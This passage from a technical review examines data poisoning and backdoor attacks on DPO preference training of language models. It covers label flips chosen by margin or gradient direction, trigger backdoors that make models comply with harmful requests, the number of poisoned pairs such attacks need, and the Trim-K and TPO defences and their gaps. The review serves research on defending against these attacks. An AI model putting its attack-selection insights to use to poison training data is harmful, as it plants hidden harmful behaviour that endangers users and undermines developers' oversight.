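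Vulnerability varied widely between models. Averaged over the four targets, the first attack raised the frequency of mentions by less than 1 percentage point in Yi 1.5 9B and by 82 points in Qwen 1.5 14B. Larger models were not consistently less vulnerable. Llama 2 was much more vulnerable at 7B than at 13B (67 points against 12), while in the Qwen 2.5 family the effect rose from 8 points at 0.5B to 78 at 14B, then fell to 54 at 32B. Under the label-flip attack, each larger Qwen 2.5 model was more vulnerable than the one before. Results from three models of about 7B are therefore weak evidence for any claim about what poisoning rate DPO in general can withstand.

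Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a curve in which the logarithm of the mention frequency rises in a straight line with the rate. They conclude that even minimal poisoning can substantially change a model's behaviour. Their own equations point the other way at low rates. For Llama 3 8B and one of the brands, the fit is

```
log(frequency) = 143.37 × poisoning rate − 7.41
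```

With natural logarithms, this gives a frequency of about 0.06% with no poison, 0.12% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, and 4.5% at 3%. The frequency doubles at 0.5% but remains negligible. Random poisoning in the 2024 paper follows a similar pattern, with almost no effect at 0.5% and a strong one by 4% or 5%. The fit cannot hold at high rates, where it would predict frequencies above 100%.

Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, extended the question to models that take images as well as text. They kept every prompt, response and label correct but altered the training images too slightly for a person to notice. They aimed to make the model give a specific wrong answer about ordinary images, such as the wrong colour for a traffic light, without a trigger. Their best result across four models from two families was a 98% success rate with 2% of the data poisoned.

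They also measured how much selection contributed. On the smallest Qwen model, choosing which examples to alter by their estimated effect, rather than at random, raised success from 74% to 80%, from 60% to 67% and from 92% to 98% on three tasks. Plain label flipping did about as well as the full method. The gains of 6 or 7 points are small compared with those from margin selection in the 2024 paper, though success rates above 90% leave little room for improvement. Their selection score estimates how far each example's gradient pushes towards the attacker's goal. The gradient method that worked poorly for Pathmanathan and colleagues instead compared each pair with the average gradient of the data, so its failure doesn't show that gradients are useless for selection.

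### The number of poisoned pairs, or their share?

All these thresholds are percentages, which makes sense only if an attacker needs ten times as many poisoned pairs when the dataset is ten times larger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that this kind of scaling did not hold in earlier stages of training. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model write gibberish when its input contained a trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

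They found much the same in supervised fine-tuning, using a backdoor that made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

If preference training worked this way, the number of poisoned pairs (212) would matter more than their share of the dataset (0.5%). In a dataset of a million pairs, 212 would be about 0.02%, and an attacker choosing from that many could probably find 212 with even larger margins.

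Souly and colleagues did not test preference training, however. In their fine-tuning experiments, they always matched the number of clean refusals of harmful requests to the number of poisoned examples. The extra clean data consisted of harmless instructions, which don't directly oppose the backdoor. In a harmlessness dataset, by contrast, nearly every clean pair teaches the model to prefer the safer response, so adding clean pairs also adds training that opposes the backdoor, at least until the model has learned to tell triggered prompts from ordinary ones.

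Rando and Tramèr had earlier suggested that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model sees. One epoch at 5% produced a stronger backdoor than two epochs at 3%, although it exposed the model to fewer poisoned prompts (about 2,130 versus 2,550). But the 3% run used only 1,276 different poisoned prompts, each seen twice, so the 5% run had more distinct examples as well as a higher rate. Because the dataset stayed the same size, the comparison can't separate these two effects. Pathmanathan and colleagues also kept the dataset size fixed, so their 0.5% figure could equally reflect the number of poisoned pairs, 212.

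## Mathematical analyses of corrupted preferences, and training methods built on them

Experiments on a few models cannot show whether DPO is weaker than PPO-based RLHF in general, or why flipping some pairs does more damage than flipping others. Several groups have since studied these questions with proofs, and two have used the mathematics to design more robust versions of DPO. The proofs concern a much simpler kind of model than a chatbot.

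### Log-linear policies

A log-linear policy uses a fixed function to turn each prompt and response into a list of numbers, called features. It multiplies each feature by a trainable parameter and adds up the products. The probability of a response is proportional to the exponential of that sum. Researchers can build such a policy by freezing an existing language model, using its internal representation of each response as the features, and training a single layer of weights on top.

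Let v be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one, θ the parameters in training, and θ₀ those of the reference model. The factor that makes the probabilities sum to 1 is the same for both responses, so it cancels:

```
margin = β × (θ − θ₀) · v
```

DPO then becomes logistic regression. Every local minimum of its loss is a global minimum, and adding a penalty on the squared distance from θ₀ gives the loss exactly one minimum, where the gradient is zero. Researchers can therefore study where training will end without running it. They can't do this for a network with seven billion parameters, whose features change as it trains.

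### Is DPO safer when the attacker's target is far away?

In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika and colleagues study an attacker who adds pairs to a clean dataset so that the trained model ends up close to a chosen target. They assume that the attacker knows the whole set-up and can write responses with any features. For log-linear policies, they prove a lower bound on the number of pairs the attacker must add. Leaving out rounding and a small tolerance, it is

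```
added pairs ≥ (λ / 0.28) × distance² − clean pairs
```

Here the distance is between the target's parameters and the reference model's, and λ is the strength of the squared-distance penalty. They combine this with an upper bound for RLHF and conclude that DPO becomes less susceptible than RLHF as the target gets farther from the reference model. A model that complies with harmful requests seems like a distant target, so this conclusion appears to contradict Pathmanathan and colleagues.

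However, the bound is uninformative for large datasets. At the end of training, the gradients from the preference pairs and the penalty cancel. Taking their inner product with the displacement from the reference model to the trained one shows that λ × distance² equals the sum, over all pairs, of each pair's margin times its gradient weight. That product is at most about 0.28, reached at a margin of about 1.28. So with N pairs, the trained model's distance from the reference is at most about the square root of 0.28 × N / λ, whatever the labels.

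For the 42,537 harmlessness pairs and λ = 1, that limit is about 109. The bound is therefore positive only for targets further away than the model could move by training on the original dataset, whether clean or relabelled. For closer targets, it doesn't show that the attacker has to add any pairs. The usual DPO loss doesn't include this penalty, and as λ shrinks towards zero, the bound becomes uninformative at every distance.

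Nika and colleagues note this condition but argue that it isn't restrictive, because an attacker's target usually differs a lot from the reference model. In a later log-linear experiment, Yang and colleagues trained on 160,000 pairs and aimed their attack at a target about 20 away from the reference model. At λ = 1, the bound would become informative only for targets more than 211 away.

The theorem guarantees that an attack on DPO needs at least some multiple of the pairs needed for RLHF, so it shows that DPO is harder to poison only when that multiple exceeds 1. Suppose the reward model and the policy use the same features, and the attacker aims for the reward that produces the target exactly. With 42,537 clean pairs and λ = 1, the multiple never exceeds 1 at β = 1. At β = 0.1, it passes 1 only at a distance of about 8,600, where the attacker would have to add more than 260 million pairs.

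The theorem also concerns added pairs, while the 2024 attacks flipped the labels of existing ones. A flip has the effect of adding a reversed copy of a pair and removing the original, which would otherwise counteract the copy. One flip does as much as adding two reversed copies when the margin is zero, but barely more than adding one when the margin is 3. However, an attacker who flips labels can only use responses already in the dataset, and can't write one with ideal features. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether DPO or PPO-based RLHF is easier to poison with flips.

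### What a flip does to the gradient

In May 2026, Yang and colleagues proved that flipping a label in a log-linear policy shifts the DPO gradient by a fixed vector, whatever the current margin. The proof takes two lines. Writing m for the margin under the original label, the pair's gradient is

```
before the flip:  −β × σ(−m) × v
after the flip:   +β × σ(m) × v
```

The difference is β × (σ(m) + σ(−m)) × v, and since σ(m) + σ(−m) is always 1, this is simply βv.

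The attacker must then find a small set of pairs whose vectors add up to the shift they want. An exact solution is hard to find for large datasets, but a greedy method can work well. It repeatedly picks the pair whose vector points most nearly in the required direction and subtracts that vector from the shift still needed. In a test with 50 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which comes from Reddit, this method recovered all seven flips of an attack that the researchers had constructed in advance. The test shows that the method can find a solution, but not that a useful attack on a real dataset would need so few flips.

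They also prove limits on the effect of K flips. The combined length of the vectors grows in proportion to K if they all point the same way, but only with the square root of K if their directions are unrelated. A dataset that covers many separate preferences should therefore be harder to poison with a few flips than one that repeats the same preference. Harmlessness data may be closer to the repetitive kind, since nearly every pair favours the safer response.

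### Why flipping pairs with large margins does more harm

The constant shift casts doubt on Pathmanathan and colleagues' suggestion that margin selection works by maximizing error. Flipping a pair with a larger margin produces a larger loss, but flipping shifts the gradient by the same amount for any two pairs whose vectors have the same length.

A more likely reason is the direction of the vectors. Among all sets of K pairs, the K with the largest margins together push hardest against the direction that clean training learned. This is an inference from the theorem, and neither group of researchers has tested it directly.

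Later experiments by Yang and colleagues offer some indirect support. They flipped 30% of the 160,000 Stanford pairs and trained log-linear policies on the result. They measured the damage as the KL divergence (how much two probability distributions differ) between each policy and one trained on clean data. Random flips gave 0.041, and flipping the pairs with the longest vectors gave 0.155. An attack that chose flips for their direction, aiming at the mirror image of the clean solution on the opposite side of the reference model, gave 0.289, nearly twice the divergence from choosing by length.

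The same reasoning could explain why flipping the 25% of pairs with the largest margins did about as much damage to Mistral as flipping 50% at random. At the start of training, flipping a chosen set of pairs also cancels the clean signal along the learned direction if the pairs' margins add up to half of the total. If this explanation is right, the top quarter should account for roughly half of the total margin, which researchers could check without training another model.

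It is less clear how far this carries over to real language models. Yang and colleagues show that for any differentiable model, including a neural network, the current margin still cancels out of the shift. But a difference between two gradients replaces v, and this difference changes as the model trains, so a pair that points along the learned direction at the end of clean training may not have done so at the start.

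The analysis applies even less directly to backdoors, because adding a trigger to the prompt changes the features as well as the label. The shift is therefore no longer βv, though margin selection may still help because it picks pairs with clearly different responses.

### Why a small β can weaken a flip and still help the attacker

Yang and colleagues also prove that an attack needs at least G / 2β flips, where G is the size of the clean gradient at the target. They remark that a smaller β makes each flip weaker, so cancelling a fixed gradient may take more flips. But in the 2024 experiments, a smaller β made Llama easier to poison.

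The two results are compatible because the remark holds the clean gradient fixed. In practice, lowering β weakens the gradients of both the clean and the poisoned pairs. Without the squared-distance penalty, the log-linear loss depends on the parameters only through β × (θ − θ₀). Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 therefore leaves the final margins and the poisoned pairs' share of the influence unchanged, but moves the parameters ten times as far from the reference model. The remark matters more when the penalty is present, because the penalty does not shrink with β.

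### Trim-K: dropping the pairs that could do most damage

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues used the constant shift to build a defence. Since a flip shifts the gradient by βv, the length of βv measures how much harm flipping that pair could do. Flipping the label reverses the vector but doesn't change its length, so the defender can compute this score from poisoned data. Trim-K removes the K pairs with the highest scores, without trying to identify which pairs the attacker flipped, and trains on the rest. K is the largest number of flips the defender expects.

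Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but gives the top K less weight. The pair at rank r gets weight exp(−(K + 1 − r) / τ), and pairs outside the top K keep full weight. The method approaches Trim-K as τ shrinks and ordinary DPO as τ grows.

The guarantee for Trim-K covers every possible set of up to K flips. Let δ be the highest score among the remaining pairs and N the size of the dataset. The gradient on the trimmed, poisoned data then differs from the clean gradient by at most

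```
(effect of trimming on the clean gradient) + K × δ / (N − K)
```

If training stays within a bounded region, this also limits how far the final policy can drift from the clean one.

This guarantee doesn't show that trimming helps. For ordinary DPO, the constant shift limits the damage from K flips to the sum of the K highest scores, divided by N. The paper's closed-form bound for Trim-K contains that quantity plus two more terms, so it is always looser. The version above can be tighter, but it depends on how trimming affects the clean gradient, which a defender can't calculate without clean labels. The researchers note that their theorem doesn't rank the methods.

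The results on the 160,000 Stanford pairs depend heavily on the attack. The table gives KL divergence from the clean policy (lower is better) when 30% of the labels are flipped. "Penalty" means the squared-distance penalty, and rDPO is an existing correction for random label errors.

| Training method | Random flips | Longest vectors | Aimed at mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
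| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| rDPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Trim-K does extremely well against the attack on the longest vectors, but in that test the attacker and the defender rank the pairs by the same score. Trimming removes every flipped pair, and the remaining degradation of 0.018 comes from discarding 48,000 pairs. Trimming that many pairs from clean data causes the same degradation, while Soft-Trim-K causes only 0.007.

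Against the aimed attack, plain trimming is worse than doing nothing. It removed only 42% of the flipped pairs, along with nearly 28,000 clean ones, so the share of flipped labels fell only from 30% to about 25%. The penalty alone reduces the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130, and adding trimming lowers it only to 0.118.

Yang and colleagues repeated the aimed attack on 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets, at poisoning rates from 5% to 30%. Their figures come from comparing policies on only two responses per prompt, so they aren't on the same scale as those above.

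| Dataset | Poisoning rate | DPO | DPO with penalty | Trim-K | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| | 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 |
| Anthropic | 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| | 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| | 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.030 |

At a 5% poisoning rate, the penalty moves the policy further from the clean policy than the attack does. Adding trimming to the penalty makes almost no difference at either rate on Anthropic's data. The lowest rate tested is ten times the 0.5% headline figure in Pathmanathan et al. (2024), and there is no evidence that these methods would be worth using at such low rates.

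Choosing K is also difficult. With 20% of the labels flipped, the researchers tried several values and picked the best one using a clean policy, which a real defender would not have. For plain Trim-K, the best value was zero, meaning no trimming, in eight of nine runs. With the penalty, the value of K made little difference.

### TPO: limiting how confident the model becomes

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, take a different approach. Their main concern is a mismatch between the training data and the conditions in which people use the model. They train against plausible changes in the mix of user groups, in the prompts and in the preferences themselves. The part for preferences is the most relevant to label flips. It assumes that each label could be wrong with probability up to ρ and minimizes the worst-case loss, which works out as

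```
DPO loss + ρ × max(margin, 0)
```

Increasing the margin on a pair always reduces the ordinary DPO loss. With the extra term, the loss is lowest at a margin of log((1 − ρ) / ρ), where the model assigns the recorded preference a probability of 1 − ρ. For ρ = 0.05, the margin is about 2.9 and the probability is 95%.

rDPO does almost the opposite. If it assumes that 30% of labels are wrong, its loss is the DPO loss minus 0.75 times the margin, so it pushes harder towards the recorded labels. This makes up for the signal that random flips cancel out. When an attacker has chosen the flips, it also amplifies the attack, which probably explains its score of 1.079 in the Stanford test.

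Jian and Yang tested TPO on Llama 3.2 1B, flipping preference labels either at random or on the pairs with the largest margins. They took the margins from a reward model, so their selection method differs slightly from the 2024 paper's. They measured how often the trained model ranked the responses correctly on clean test pairs. Every method got worse as the poisoning rate rose. rDPO was best against random flips, while TPO generally beat ordinary DPO. Against the margin-based attack, a method called Dr.DPO did well at low rates, and TPO beat all the others at higher ones.

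These results come from a real language model, which makes them more relevant to chatbots than the Trim-K results. The main Trim-K experiments trained policies with 384 parameters on top of a frozen text encoder, and a preliminary extension used a network with one hidden layer of eight units. Jian and Yang also trained models of up to 8 billion parameters with TPO and found that the models largely kept their general abilities, but those runs had no poisoned data.

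Neither defence has been tested against a backdoor. Trim-K relies on a score that an attacker can't change by flipping labels but can change by adding a trigger to the prompt. TPO limits the margin on poisoned and clean pairs alike, so a model trained with ρ = 0.05 could still learn to prefer the harmful response with 95% probability when the trigger is present. At β = 0.1, that margin allows the log-ratios of the two responses to differ by about 29, which is probably more than enough for a working backdoor.
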